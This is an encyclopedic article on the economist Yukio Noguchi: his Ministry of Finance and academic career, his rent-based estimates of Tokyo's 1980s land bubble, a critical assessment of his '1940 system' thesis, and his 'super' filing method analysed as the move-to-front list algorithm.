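# Yukio Noguchi: economist, former Ministry of Finance official and writer on digital technology

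## Who is Yukio Noguchi, and how did an engineer become an economist?

Yukio Noguchi (野口悠紀雄, born in Tokyo in 1940) is a Japanese economist who trained as an engineer, worked at the Ministry of Finance and then taught at Hitotsubashi University, the University of Tokyo and Waseda University. The National Diet Library's *野口, 悠紀雄, 1940-* (1979) lists his fields as finance theory and the Japanese economy. General readers in Japan may know him for his thesis that the country kept a wartime economic system long after 1945 (the "1940 system"), his best-selling book on filing papers, or his writing on the internet, blockchain and AI. Asahi Noguchi, who joined the Bank of Japan's policy board, is a different economist.

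### From engineering to the Ministry of Finance

In *Economic History of Japan after the Pacific War*, Noguchi (2015) tells the country's postwar history alongside his own, starting from his first memory, an air raid on Tokyo when he was four. He graduated from the Faculty of Engineering of the University of Tokyo in 1963 and joined the Ministry of Finance in 1964. He became an economist by studying in the United States, where he earned a master's degree in economics at the University of California, Los Angeles, and then a doctorate in the subject at Yale in 1972.

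The ministry (Ōkurashō until 2001, Zaimushō since) draws up the national budget and runs the tax system. Until the late 1990s it also supervised the banks, which gave its officials powers that few finance ministries have. The Cabinet Office's history of the period gives several examples in its chapter on the boom of the late 1980s, *景気拡大と株価・地価の高騰* ("Economic expansion and the surge in share and land prices"). After the stock market crash of October 1987, the ministry loosened the accounting rules for certain investment trusts, and insurers and trust banks started buying shares the next day. In December 1989 a newspaper reported that the Bank of Japan was about to raise interest rates, and the finance minister, Ryutaro Hashimoto, said he would have the decision withdrawn. The bank raised rates a few days later anyway, but the quarrel gave many people the impression that it answered to the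 ministry. Noguchi had left the ministry for academia well before these events.

### The university posts

The National Institute of Informatics' grant database, in its entry *NOGUCHI Yukio*, lists Noguchi as professor of economics at Hitotsubashi from 1987 to 1993, at the University of Tokyo in 1999 and 2000, and at Waseda in 2005 and 2006. The database covers only years when he took part in a funded project, so he may have held each post for longer. Hitotsubashi later made him professor emeritus.

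At Tokyo he was the first director of a centre for what its founders called advanced economic engineering (先端経済工学研究センター). English sources call it either a research centre or an institute. There he led a study of links between universities and industry. Other projects he joined compared government and industry in growing and declining sectors, Japan with Britain, and Japan with Korea. At Waseda he joined one that compared methods for valuing business investments.

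He was also a visiting professor at Stanford. An undated profile from the university's Asia-Pacific centre, APARC's *Yukio Noguchi*, still describes the post as current, but that is out of date. His 2015 biography lists the post between Tokyo and Waseda, which suggests he held it some time between 2000 and 2005. At Waseda he taught in the graduate school of finance, and in April 2011 he became an adviser to the university's Institute of Finance, the last post in that biography.

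The grant records also list him on projects led by other people at Saitama and Hokkaido universities in 1986–88 and at Aoyama Gakuin University in 2004–06. These records don't show whether he taught at any of the three. The fifteen years between his Yale doctorate and the first dated entry at Hitotsubashi are long enough for an earlier post at Saitama, and there is a smaller gap between Tokyo and Waseda.

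Three of his books mark the stages of his academic work. 『情報の経済理論』 ("The Economic Theory of Information", 1974), published two years after his doctorate, applied economic theory to information. 『財政危機の構造』 ("The Structure of the Fiscal Crisis", 1980) turned to the public finances, his old ministry's field. 『バブルの経済学』 ("The Economics of the Bubble", 1992) appeared after the collapse of the boom he had been studying for years. APARC credits his books with six prizes, without specifying which book won which: the Nikkei, Mainichi Economist, Suntory, Kagami and Yoshino Sakuzo prizes, and one from the Japan Association for Real Estate Study. The real-estate prize was presumably for his work on land, which included a 1989 book, *Tochi no keizaigaku* ("The Economics of Land").

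### The case for a land bubble

In January 1991 Noguchi presented a paper on land at a conference of American and Japanese economists. Its main calculation uses rents and prices from 1987, when the Tokyo boom was most intense. Noguchi (1994), in *Land Prices and House Prices in Japan*, records that official residential land prices in the city's central wards rose about two and a half times between January 1986 and January 1988, while incomes grew by roughly 10 per cent. The usual limit of what a worker could afford was five years' salary, but an average condominium in Greater Tokyo cost 5.4 years' salary in 1986 and 8.6 in 1989.

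Noguchi noticed a gap between land prices and rents. Office space in Tokyo's Marunouchi business district rented for only about twice the London rate, although land in Tokyo cost many times more than in London. This is odd if the price of land comes from the rent it will earn.

His definitions are short. The *fundamental price* of land is the present value of its future rents, meaning the sum that those rents are worth today once each has been discounted for the wait. The *bubble* is whatever the market price contains beyond that. For a plot whose net rent grows at a steady rate, the textbook formula is

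P = R / (r − g)

where R is next year's rent, r the return that investors require and g the yearly growth of the rent. Take a plot that will earn 1 million yen next year, with r at 5 per cent and g at 2 per cent. Its fundamental price is 1 million divided by 0.03, or about 33 million yen. If it sells for 70 million, the other 37 million is bubble, a little over half the price.

The distinction mattered for policy. When land prices rise because land has become more productive, they indicate where land is most useful, and a government that wants them lower should add supply or move activity elsewhere. Prices in a bubble don't provide that information, so the government can act to lower them directly.

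To apply the idea to real sites, Noguchi wrote down what an owner must earn on land and building together:

(L + nB)r = anR − tL − snB

Here L is the price of a square metre of land, n the floor space built on it, B the building cost per square metre of floor, a the share of the floor that can be let, and R the yearly rent. The property taxes on land and building are t and s. On the left is the return the owner requires, and on the right is the rent left after tax. Solving for L gives the price that the rent can justify:

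L = [anR − (r + s)nB] / (r + t)

One example is Nakano, a residential district west of the centre, where apartments rented for about 42,000 yen per square metre a year. Noguchi put building costs at 180,000 yen per square metre, r at 4.11 per cent, t at 0.5 per cent and s at 1.4 per cent, with one square metre of house per square metre of land. If the whole floor can be let, the building accounts for 9,900 yen of the rent, leaving 32,100 for the land. Dividing that by 0.0461 gives a land price of just under 700,000 yen per square metre. Noguchi's own figure is 710,000, and the official price was 1.1 million.

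| Residential area | Official price, 1987 (million yen per m²) | Price justified by rent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoto | 5.45 | 1.31 | 4.2 |
| Yotsuya | 4.45 | 1.53 | 2.9 |
| Jiyugaoka | 1.70 | 0.73 | 2.3 |
| Nakano | 1.10 | 0.71 | 1.5 |
| Musashi-Koganei | 0.48 | 0.36 | 1.3 |
| Hiyoshi | 0.54 | 0.49 | 1.1 |

He estimated that prices were, on average, about twice their theoretical level, and found much the same for most of the office sites he examined in Tokyo. Prices ranged from four times the theoretical level at Shoto to close to it at Hiyoshi.

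The method has a weakness, which he partly acknowledged. He had no independent way of knowing r, so he chose the figures that made the formula fit Otemachi, a fully developed business district where he expected little speculation. The results therefore show how expensive other places were compared with Otemachi, and would miss a bubble in Otemachi itself. The formula also has no separate term for rent growth, which has to be included in r, and r is the same everywhere. A district where buyers had good reason to expect faster growth, for example because offices were about to replace small houses, would wrongly appear to have a bubble.

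His second test used data for all 47 prefectures from 1977 to 1987, rather than depending on Otemachi. He estimated how land prices moved with output per unit of urban land, the real interest rate, population growth and the mix of industries. The equation fitted well almost everywhere, and it fitted Tokyo and Osaka until the mid-1980s. After that, actual prices in those two regions rose above the estimates. In 1987 the equation left 54 per cent of the actual price in Tokyo unexplained, so the market price was a little more than double the explained one. The best thing in the paper is that two different methods gave about the same answer.

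Noguchi concluded that lenders had financed most of the speculative land buying. Companies outside finance bought 28 trillion yen of land, net of sales, between 1985 and 1989, about 25 trillion more than in the previous five years. Over the same period, banks and other lenders increased their loans to real estate businesses by about 40 trillion yen, of which only 12 trillion went into buildings and other fixed investment.

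A bubble could explain the jump in land prices in the late 1980s, but land had been expensive for decades, and Noguchi rejected the common explanation that Japan is short of space. Landowners in Greater Tokyo had 65,000 hectares of farmland, car parks and vacant sites that could take housing, an area as large as the city's 23 wards. They kept it idle because the rules rewarded them for doing so. The property tax had shrunk to about 0.06 per cent of market value. The inheritance tax counted land at half its price or less, so a person with assets of 100 million yen could borrow 200 million, buy land and leave a taxable estate of zero. The Land Lease Law, which the government had tightened during the war to protect the families of conscripted men from eviction, made it so hard to end a lease that few owners would grant one. Noguchi would later find wartime measures that had outlived their purpose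 in much of the Japanese economy. He wanted a higher property tax, leases that really ended on their expiry date, and government bonds whose value rose with land prices, so that people who wanted land only as an asset could hold the bonds instead and let others use the land.

### Who disagreed, and what prices did next

The economist Takahiro Miyao argued in 1988 that changes in industry, cities and interest rates fully explained the movement of land prices. A government advisory council had taken a similar view in October 1987, blaming the boom mainly on a sudden demand for offices in central Tokyo, though it conceded that speculation had played a part. The National Land Agency had forecast in 1985 that the city would need another 5,000 hectares of office floor by 2000, the equivalent of 250 skyscrapers, and only 0.2 per cent of Tokyo's office space was empty at the time.

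Noguchi had two replies. First, office rents in Tokyo rose to 2.3 times their 1980 level by 1989, but land prices in the commercial districts rose to 4.1 times theirs. Second, if the crowding of business into Tokyo was the cause, land prices in Osaka should not have risen. But they had more than quadrupled by 1990, while Osaka's office rents had risen only a little faster than the national economy.

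Interest rates are harder for him to dismiss. In the example above, cutting r from 5 to 4 per cent raises the value of the plot from 33 million yen to 50 million. Raising the expected growth of rents from 2 to 3 per cent as well brings it to 100 million, so a buyer who pays 70 million has found a bargain. Long-term rates in Japan fell from 6.6 per cent in October 1985 to 3.8 per cent in May 1987. If buyers had treated the lower rate as permanent, that alone would have justified a rise of about three-quarters in the price of land with a constant rent. Noguchi's regression predicts a rise of only about 8 per cent for a fall of that proportion, because land prices in his data had hardly responded to interest rates. He took this as a sign that landowners look past temporary swings in rates, which is reasonable for an asset that lasts for ever, but a good part of his 54 per cent depends on that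 interpretation.

Many later writers agree with Noguchi that there was a bubble but think it began after the year he measured. According to *景気拡大と株価・地価の高騰*, a common view is that interest rates and expected earnings can explain share and land prices up to 1987, and that only the rise of 1988 and 1989 needs a further explanation.

Land prices in Tokyo's wards stopped rising in 1988. The boom moved to the Osaka region, where residential land prices doubled in two years, and then to Nagoya and smaller cities. The Bank of Japan raised its main lending rate from 2.5 per cent in May 1989 to 6 per cent in August 1990, and in April 1990 the Ministry of Finance restricted bank lending to real estate companies. Prices fell sharply in parts of Osaka within months. When the conference papers came out as a book in 1994, its editors, Noguchi and Poterba, wrote of concern over the fragility of some Japanese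 financial institutions. Prices kept falling for another decade. 櫻川 and 櫻川 (Sakuragawa and Sakuragawa), in *地価変動に翻弄された日本経済* ("The Japanese economy at the mercy of land prices"), put the value of all land in Japan at about 2,400 trillion yen at the 1990 peak and about 1,200 trillion in 2005.

The halving of land prices only loosely matches what one would expect if land had been selling at twice its justified price. Noguchi's figure of 54 per cent applied only to Tokyo in 1987, when he found no bubble outside the Tokyo and Osaka areas. The fall also took fifteen years, during which the economy stagnated and the outlook for rents worsened with it. The land ministry, MLIT, explains the fall without a bubble in Noguchi's sense. In its account, buyers had long built rising rents into the price, and falling interest rates magnified the effect. When people stopped expecting rents to rise, land prices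 sank slowly to what the land's ordinary income could support. Prices alone cannot show which explanation is right, because a buyer who wrongly expects rents to grow for ever will pay as much as one who is counting on a quick resale.

Offices are a better test, because demand for them was supposed to be the sound part of the boom. Tokyo did need the space, and by 2000 it was using about 7,700 hectares of office floor, only about 1,000 less than the Land Agency had forecast in 1985. The land had still lost much of its value.

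## What is the "1940 system", and how well does the thesis stand up?

The "1940 system" is Noguchi's name for a set of economic institutions that the Japanese government built around 1940 to fight a war and that, in his view, continued to shape the economy long after the defeat. Noguchi (2004), in *Deflation-Indexed Debts and the Reform of the 1940 System*, argues that the government deliberately introduced lifetime employment, pay that rises with age and companies' dependence on banks, which many people regard as old Japanese customs. Before then, he argues, Japan had a market economy in which large shareholders were powerful. If he is right, Japanese culture does not prevent these practices from being changed.

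He first made this kind of argument in a 1977 magazine essay with Eisuke Sakakibara, another economist from the Ministry of Finance. They described the ministry and the Bank of Japan as the arbiters of a controlled economy that the war had created and the American Occupation had failed to dismantle, and they doubted that it could survive in a changing world. The name "1940 system" came later. Noguchi wrote *Leaving the "1940" System and Moving into a New System* (1996) shortly after the election of July 1993, in which the Liberal Democratic Party lost its majority. His book 『1940年体制』 ("The 1940 System"), subtitled "Farewell to the wartime economy", followed in 1995. When DeWit (1995), in *The 1940 System*, told an online forum of Japan scholars about the book that August, the University of Tokyo bookshop had already sold out of it. Noguchi also published a four-page version for economists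 abroad, *The 1940 system* (1998), in the American Economic Review.

### What the war changed

The thesis centres on company finance. Before the war, large companies raised much of their money by selling shares and bonds to investors, which economists call direct finance. When Japan invaded China in 1937, the government needed to move money into munitions. A law passed that year gave it control over finance for new equipment, and a 1939 decree made shares less attractive by limiting dividends. From 1941, groups of banks lent jointly to war industries. This was indirect finance, in which savers put their money in banks and the banks lend it to companies. A government can direct a limited number of banks much more easily than a whole stock market.

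*Japan's Financial Intermediation Structure in the 1940s* (Utsunomiya, 2013) reconstructs the country's financial accounts for 1941 to 1948 and shows the size of the shift from securities to loans. At the end of 1941, securities made up 55 per cent of what private companies and households owed, and loans 44 per cent. Loans had overtaken securities by March 1945 and were twice as large as securities a year later. By March 1949, loans made up 85 per cent of the total.

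These figures support Noguchi on the starting point, since loans began to grow relative to shares in 1937 and 1938. But nearly half of the rise after 1941 came after March 1946, when the war was over. Some of that late rise occurred because the accounts record shares at book value, so a share issued in 1935 stayed at its old price while postwar inflation raised the yen value of each new loan. The rest was a real increase in borrowing, because companies could not draw on their frozen deposits and had to take out loans.

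The Bank of Japan Law of 1942 tied the central bank to the state. *讀書心得 - 日本戰後經濟史* ("Reading notes: Japan's postwar economic history"), a blogger's notes on Noguchi's 2015 book, cites its second article, which required the bank to treat achieving national goals as its mission. The law remained in force for half a century after the war. The Ministry of Finance kept its powers for as long, and according to the economist Richard Werner they extended to customs, securities trading and international capital flows.

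The 1940 tax reform made employers deduct income tax from wages, and Japanese employers still do. The practice has clearly survived, but it is weak evidence of anything peculiar to Japan, because the United States and Britain also introduced it during the war and kept it.

Grants to local government support the thesis better. DeWit (1995), in *Legacy of the 1940 Fiscal System*, describes a prewar system in which transfers from the centre were negligible and tax rates differed widely between localities. The 1940 reform set standard rates and paid part of the national income tax to local authorities according to need. An American mission under the economist Carl Shoup tried to undo this in 1949 and 1950. It proposed stronger local taxes and an independent commission, with most members from local government, to share out the grants. Within a few years the Japanese government absorbed the commission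 into a national agency and went back to paying out a fixed share of national taxes. By 1995 more than half of the central government's current spending went to local authorities.

Reformers removed this wartime institution and officials restored it, which suggests that it served someone's interests and did not survive by inertia. The idea was also older than the war. Home Ministry officials had wanted redistribution in the interwar years, but big business had blocked them.

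Labour practices are harder to trace to wartime policy. During the war the state replaced independent unions with a patriotic association that had a branch in each workplace, with both managers and workers as members. After 1945 workers formed new unions, again mostly organised by company. Noguchi sees these company unions, lifetime employment and seniority pay as products of the war. He believes the government introduced the last two to raise productivity.

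Under the Food Control Law of 1942, the state bought rice from farmers and rationed it to consumers. It paid tenant farmers more for their rice than it paid landlords, so landlords were already in a weaker position when the Occupation redistributed their land. The wartime protection of tenants, which Noguchi blamed for Tokyo's idle plots, covered rented houses as well as leased land.

### Why it helped growth and then, he argues, held it back

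Noguchi does not think the system was bad from the start. Steelworks and shipyards need large, long-term loans, which banks supplied. The government capped interest rates on deposits and kept new banks out, so loans were cheap and officials had influence over who got them. After the war, officials ranked industries for loans. Tetsuji Okazaki and Masahiro Okuno-Fujiwara, two economists who studied the same institutions, found that this ranking worked almost exactly like the one under the 1937 law.

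"The Corporate Family Defeats the Oil Shock" is a chapter in Noguchi's 2015 history. Oil prices jumped in 1973, and countries where wages rose with prices had long periods of inflation. A union that covers a single company has a reason to limit its wage demands, because its members lose their jobs if the company fails, while one that covers a whole trade has less reason to care about any one employer.

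In the 1990s, by this account, the same arrangements became a burden. Manufacturers elsewhere in Asia were catching up, and Noguchi, by then a professor at Aoyama Gakuin University, noted that South Korea's steel and shipbuilding industries had become more productive than Japan's. In 2002, new companies such as Microsoft, Intel and Cisco led the American stock market, while long-established telecom and car companies still led Japan's. Noguchi said this was because employees who left large companies to start businesses had nowhere to return to if they failed, and because banks were unwilling to fund risky ventures.

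The clearest account of how the first period led to the second is a summary by the blogger totodaisuke (2008) of an earlier Noguchi history, 『戦後日本経済史』 ("Economic History of Postwar Japan"). According to this summary, the government kept traditional commercial banks alive after financial markets had changed, and this caused the bubble, its collapse and the long slump. The first step fits how large companies were raising money. Borrowing supplied 43 per cent of the funds that listed companies raised in 1971–75, but only 12 per cent in 1981–85 and 3 per cent in 1986–90. Banks that were losing their best customers had a strong reason to lend to property companies. The same figures also count against Noguchi's 2004 claim that changes to the financial system had been "more or less marginal", because large companies had nearly stopped depending on bank loans before the slump began.

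Many economists blamed the slump on deflation instead, and wanted the Bank of Japan to announce an inflation target. Noguchi replied with the Fisher equation:

i = r + π*

Here i is the nominal interest rate, the one in the loan contract, r is the real rate, which allows for changes in prices, and π* is expected inflation. Supporters of a target thought that a higher π* would lower r and encourage investment. Noguchi held that conditions in the real economy determine r, so a higher π* would raise i instead. Suppose r is 2 per cent and people expect prices to fall by 1 per cent a year, roughly the Japanese rate at the time. Then i settles at 1 per cent, and the borrower is no worse off than with stable prices and a rate of 2 per cent.

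The argument fails when i reaches zero, because it can hardly go lower. Then r equals the expected rate of deflation, and raising π* does make borrowing cheaper, as supporters of the target said. Noguchi accepted this limit and proposed that the government offer loans whose interest rate falls as deflation gets worse. But with rates already near zero, such a loan would need a negative rate. The state would be paying people to borrow, which is close to the support for indebted companies that he wanted to end.

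If the same institutions explain both Japan's boom and its slump, a change in the world economy has to explain the difference. Noguchi says this too, citing the end of the Cold War and new information technology. But the thesis then needs evidence that Japan would have adapted better with different institutions. Comparing the largest American and Japanese companies is weak evidence for that, since few other rich countries produced a company like Microsoft either.

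### Okazaki and Okuno-Fujiwara

Other scholars had looked for the origins of postwar Japan in the war before Noguchi did. DeWit lists three Americans who wrote on the subject in the 1980s, including the historian John Dower. In *The Useful War*, Dower argued that the picture of Japan as a ruined country in 1945 is misleading, because mobilisation left much that the postwar economy could use. For example, two of today's five national newspapers were largely formed by wartime mergers.

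The book closest to Noguchi's is *The Japanese Economic System and its Historical Origins*, which Okuno-Fujiwara and Okazaki edited and first published in Japanese in 1993. Its chapters cover banks, company control, labour, local finance and food, nearly the same topics as Noguchi's. The Cabinet Office cited Okazaki's work and Noguchi's together when it discussed the origins of Japanese-style management in 2006.

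Noguchi mostly asks who had the power to direct money and why that power lasted, while Okazaki and Okuno-Fujiwara ask what problem each institution solved. When ten banks lend to one company, for instance, it is wasteful for all ten to inspect it. In their account, the wartime solution was for one bank to inspect the company on behalf of the rest. This grew into the postwar "main bank", a company's largest lender, which monitors it and helps it in a crisis. Their account explains more than Noguchi's because it gives companies and banks a reason to keep the arrangement after wartime controls ended. It is also easier to challenge, because it holds only if main banks actually did this job.

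Yoshiro Miwa and Mark Ramseyer say flatly in *The Beguiling Appeal of Banks* (2007) that the main bank system never existed. They make a fuller case in *The Myth of the Main Bank* (2001). They point out that no bank ever signed a contract to rescue a client or to inspect it for others, and they find it odd to suppose that large banks left promises worth billions unwritten. They also tested whether banks stood by companies in trouble. Between 1973 and 1984, 67 per cent of the largest listed companies kept the same main bank, compared with 60 per cent of those that had at least three loss-making years in a row.

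That gap is small, and the figure for companies with exactly four loss-making years was higher, at 71 per cent. The gap is wider for the big city banks alone, at 41 per cent against 26. But those percentages include companies whose main lender was always another kind of bank, so the troubled ones may have had fewer ties to the city banks at the start. The test does show that main banks gave struggling companies no special loyalty.

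Miwa and Ramseyer were arguing against the economist Masahiko Aoki, whose thesis assumes much more than Noguchi's. Noguchi's thesis requires that companies borrowed from banks and that the state could influence the banks. It does not require that the banks were good at monitoring their clients. Miwa and Ramseyer's criticism therefore weakens Okazaki's account of banking more than Noguchi's.

### Earlier origins, later origins

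Noguchi treats direct finance as normal until the 1930s, but Harada and Suzuki-Loeffelholz, in *Contributions of Bank Loans and Capital Market to Recovery*, find that companies moved from bank loans to the capital market only after the depression at the start of that decade. If they are right, the wartime government ended a fairly recent boom in shares and bonds, and Japan's return to bank lending was less of a break with its past.

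Other evidence puts the change later than 1940. Hirayama (2025), in *戦時期の企業金融* ("Corporate finance in wartime"), measured what companies earned for their shareholders before and after the cabinet approved its "New Economic System" in December 1940. Returns relative to what investors required had been falling since 1937 and did not change suddenly in 1940. The turning point in how companies were run came with the Munitions Corporation Law of October 1943. Hirayama also finds that banks became less involved with their borrowers as the war went on, even though debts were rising, and concludes that wartime finance did not lead directly into the postwar system. The date matters little to Noguchi, who says only "around the year 1940". The banks' lack of supervision is again mainly a problem for Okazaki.

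Tsuneaki Sato, in *The Japanese Economy in Search of a New Identity*, challenges Noguchi by name and dates the system's origin to the 1950s. During the war the government took over the role of shareholders but left ownership and commercial law unchanged, and some large shareholders could still dismiss managers. Sato is sure that shareholders would have regained control in peacetime if the Occupation had not broken up the zaibatsu, the family-owned business groups. Companies began to hold each other's shares as a defence against takeovers only in the 1950s and 1960s.

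Noguchi's answer to the general point about the Occupation, according to the notes on his 2015 book, is that he thinks the Americans understood Japan's institutions poorly, and that Japanese officials used this to preserve the wartime system and carry out their own reforms, including land reform. *The Transformation of the Japanese Economy* gives him some support, recording that after the Americans left, the separated zaibatsu companies regrouped and company unions became the established form. But the zaibatsu families never recovered their wealth and the former tenant farmers kept their independence, so the Occupation did change who owned wealth and land in Japan.

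Noguchi's thesis is weakest on lifetime employment. Wartime laws stopped workers from changing jobs, which Sato calls a fixing of employment by political power, but workers moved freely again as soon as the laws lapsed. Long-term employment spread in the 1950s and early 1960s, after bitter strikes over the mass dismissals of 1949. *Japan's Employment System on Trial* also stresses the role of the postwar unions, which broke down the barrier between office staff and manual workers and fought for equal treatment into the 1960s. Miwa and Ramseyer date the practice later still and argue that large companies kept their staff because judges in the 1970s would not let them lay people off. They add that Japan was not very unusual, since in 1995 the average Japanese man had been with his employer for 12.9 years, compared with 12.1 in Italy and 7.5 in the United States. None of these explanations traces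 lifetime employment to 1940, and Noguchi gives no evidence for his own in his short English statement.

The food control system kept its name, but its purpose changed. It began as a way to ration scarce rice. The shortage ended in the mid-1950s, but several attempts to abolish the system failed because farmers had become a powerful lobby. From 1960 the government set the price of rice to cover farmers' costs. Sato reasonably asks whether a system that now served producers was still the same institution. He also doubts that an economy that denied competition could have grown so fast. Noguchi's examples of suppressed competition come mostly from sectors that lagged as the economy grew.

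The war certainly could have lasting effects. In industries where the wartime government restricted the employment of men, women's share of jobs rose from 1940 relative to other industries, and the difference lasted until at least 1970. This is good evidence because the rules applied to some industries but not others. Nobody has an equally clean test for most of the institutions on Noguchi's list.

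Noguchi wants to show that Japan can change these institutions because they are recent and people made them. Much of this practical conclusion would hold even if he were wrong about when they began, since an employment system that grew out of the strikes of the 1950s is just as recent.

### What reform has removed

By the end of the 1990s the government had abolished or loosened several parts of the system.

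| Part of the 1940 system | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Bank of Japan Law (1942) | A new law replaced it in April 1998 |
| Finance ministry's supervision of banks | Passed to a separate agency in 1998 |
| Food Control Law (1942) | Repealed in 1995 |
| Wartime protection of tenants | Fixed-term leases allowed for land from 1992 and for houses from 2000; older leases keep the old rules |
| Tax deducted from wages (1940) | Still in force |
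| Grants to local government (1940) | Still in force, in the form restored in the 1950s |

The central bank reform was directly linked to the bubble. Kamikawa (2006), in *The Bubble Economy and the Bank of Japan*, reports the common view that the bank was too weak to resist when the ministry and the American government wanted easier money. The new law gave it more independence in setting interest rates. Mikitani and Kuwayama, in *Japan's new central banking law*, complain that the law's drafters left the bank's other functions under the ministry's control as far as they could.

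Now that so many of the laws are gone, Noguchi has shifted his argument towards attitudes. In the conclusion of his 2015 history, he asks whether Japan can overcome "the 1940 system in our minds". A claim about attitudes is harder to test than one about bank loans or grants, because almost any preference for state help could count as evidence.

Industrial policy is the most interesting current case. Armstrong and Urata (2026), in *Economic Security and the Revival of Industrial Policy in Japan*, describe a government that again coordinates companies, picks sectors and subsidises strategic industries such as semiconductors. Its methods date from the postwar decades, but it now uses them in response to fragile supply chains and the rivalry between the United States and China. This present sense of danger may explain the policy without any inheritance from 1940, since much of it rests on a 2022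 law and other rich countries have adopted similar measures. One could still read it as the old habit of mind that Noguchi warns about.

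## How does the "super" organising method work, and why does it save time?

In 1993, Noguchi published 『「超」整理法』 ("The 'Super' Organising Method") in Chūkō Shinsho, a series of short paperbacks for general readers. It became a best-seller, and he followed it in 1995 with a volume on time management, 『続「超」整理法・時間編』, and one on how to study, 『「超」勉強法』. The method is for paper documents, which the user keeps in order of last use and never sorts by subject.

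### Why subject files fail

Harford (2016) explains in *There's magic in mess* that sorting by subject is difficult because some documents fit several folders and others don't fit any yet. An urgent message from the boss that contains an appointment belongs in three folders. A letter may be the start of a large project or of nothing, and the person filing it can't tell which on the day it arrives. Months later, that person also has to remember which folder they chose.

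A 2001 study by Steve Whittaker and Julia Hirschberg of AT&T Labs compared office workers who put papers into an organised structure ("filers") with those who let them build up on the desk ("pilers"). The filers ended up with bloated archives because they filed papers to clear their desks before they knew whether the papers were worth keeping. One filer had material on the same business unit in five places. When the office moved and everyone had to throw paper away, the pilers coped much better. The workers had chosen their own habits, so differences in their jobs may explain part of the result, and piling papers is not quite the same as Noguchi's method. But the study does show that sorting papers too early can clutter an archive.

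### The procedure

Damommio (2008), a blogger, lists the steps for an ordinary bookcase:

1. Put all the papers on one matter in a large envelope with one end cut off, so that they slide in and out easily.
2. Write a title at the top of the envelope's edge and the date at the bottom.
3. Stand the envelope at the front of the shelf, which for Noguchi is the left end.
4. After using any envelope, put it back at the front, wherever it came from.
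5. Now and then, look through the envelopes at the far end and throw out what you no longer need.

Suppose the shelf holds envelopes A, B, C and D, from left to right. If you use C and return it to the left end, the order becomes C, A, B, D. If you then add a new envelope, E, at the left end, the order becomes E, C, A, B, D. D, which you haven't touched, is still last. An envelope's position depends only on how many others you have used or added since you last handled it. If you have used or added five others, it is sixth from the left.

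Everything has to go on this one shelf, so that a search from left to right will eventually find any paper you have kept. If a contract could also be in a drawer or in a folder marked "Legal", you might search the whole shelf and then have to start again elsewhere.

In *A Perfect Mess*, Eric Abrahamson and David Freedman say that if you turn the row on its end and remove the envelopes, you have an ordinary pile of papers on a desk. This is nearly right, since a pile also keeps recent papers on top. But the envelopes still help, because they keep related papers together and have labels you can read without lifting anything.

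### The same rule in computer science

Computer scientists call this the move-to-front rule, because each item moves to the front of the list after you use it. They had studied it long before Noguchi's book. Zal (2025) credits the first work on the problem to McCabe, who wrote about records stored one after another in a computer file.

Harford reports that Brian Christian and Tom Griffiths, in *Algorithms to Live By* (2016), compare Noguchi's shelf to a cache, the small, fast memory where a computer keeps data likely to be needed soon. When the cache is full, a common policy is to remove whatever has gone unused for longest, which programmers call "least recently used". Noguchi does the same when he clears out the right end of the shelf.

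Both depend on people and programs tending to reuse what they have just used. There is some evidence for this tendency outside computing. FoAM's reading notes on the book *Algorithms To Live By* describe a study by Anderson and Schooler of newspaper headlines, parents' speech to their children and Anderson's own e-mail. In all three, a word was most likely to appear again just after someone had used it, and the likelihood fell with time. The study covered words rather than office papers, although the e-mail came from Anderson's working life.

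### What Sleator and Tarjan proved

The strongest mathematical argument for the method is a theorem about lists in general that Sleator and Tarjan proved in *Amortized Efficiency of List Update and Paging Rules* (1985). In their model, you search a list from the front, one item at a time, so finding the item in position i takes i steps. You may then move that item any distance towards the front without adding steps, but any other swap of two neighbouring items adds one step.

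They compared move-to-front with every other strategy that searches in this way, including one that knows all future requests in advance. If both start with an empty list, then for any sequence of m operations

C(MF) ≤ 2C(A) + X(A) − F(A) − m

Here C(MF) is the total search cost under move-to-front, C(A) is the cost under the rival strategy A, and X(A) and F(A) are the numbers of paid and free swaps it uses. Sleator and Tarjan also showed that paid swaps never lower the total cost of searching and adding items, so the best strategy doesn't need them. The total cost of move-to-front is therefore less than twice that of the best possible strategy.

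The proof compares the two strategies side by side, each on its own shelf. A pair of envelopes is an *inversion* if the shelves have them in opposite orders. Someone now needs an envelope in position i on the rival's shelf and position k on Noguchi's. If x of the envelopes ahead of it on Noguchi's shelf are behind it on the rival's, the other k − 1 − x are ahead of it on both shelves. Only i − 1 envelopes are ahead of it on the rival's shelf, so k − x is at most i.

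Noguchi now moves the envelope to the front. This removes x inversions and creates k − 1 − x new ones. His search cost plus the change in inversions is

k + (k − 1 − x) − x = 2(k − x) − 1 ≤ 2i − 1

The rival took i steps for the same search. Noguchi can take much more than twice as many on a single search, but only if the move that follows removes many inversions. The number of inversions starts at zero and cannot fall below it, so he can remove only those created earlier. Over the whole sequence, his searches therefore take less than twice as many steps as the rival's. The rival's free moves only remove inversions, but each of its paid swaps can add one, which accounts for the X(A) term.

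In the model, you have to search the whole list before adding a new item, while Noguchi simply puts a new envelope at the left of the shelf. Sleator and Tarjan note that a similar result holds if adding an item is counted as taking only as many steps as its final position in the list.

### An example with three files

The theorem covers the worst case. For the average case, take three files and suppose that you need them with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If you knew these numbers, you would keep the files in that order for ever, and a search would take on average

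0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.5 looks

Under move-to-front, file j is ahead of file i whenever you used j more recently. Think back to the last time you used either of them. The chance that it was j is p_j/(p_i + p_j), where p_i and p_j are the probabilities of needing each file. Counting the files ahead of the one you want gives the average number of looks:

1 + 2Σ p_i p_j/(p_i + p_j)

The sum covers every pair of files once. The three pairs here give 0.2, 0.086 and 0.075, so the average is about 1.72 looks, compared with 2 if the files were in random order. Noguchi's shelf achieves more than half of the possible saving without its owner having to estimate any probabilities.

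The formula assumes that requests are independent, meaning that what you needed last has no effect on what you need next. Under this assumption, a slightly better rule is transposition, which moves a used file forward by only one place. *On self-organizing sequential search heuristics* proves that transposition is the more efficient of the two. In the example, it takes about 1.68 looks.

But in office work, the file someone needs next usually depends on which files they used recently, because people work on one matter for a week and then drop it. The table below gives the average number of looks needed to find an envelope on a shelf of ten, once each pattern of use has settled.

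| Pattern of use | Best fixed order | Move-to-front |
|---|---|---|
| Each envelope ten times in a row, then the next | 5.5 | 1.9 |
| Two envelopes alternately | 1.5 | 2 |
| All ten in turn, again and again | 5.5 | 10 |

In the first pattern, each new envelope takes ten looks to find the first time and one look for each of the next nine uses. No fixed order can do as well, because it doesn't adjust when the work changes. The last pattern is the worst for Noguchi, since the envelope he needs is always the one he has gone longest without using. Even then, he stays within the theorem's limit, which is exactly 10 for this pattern.

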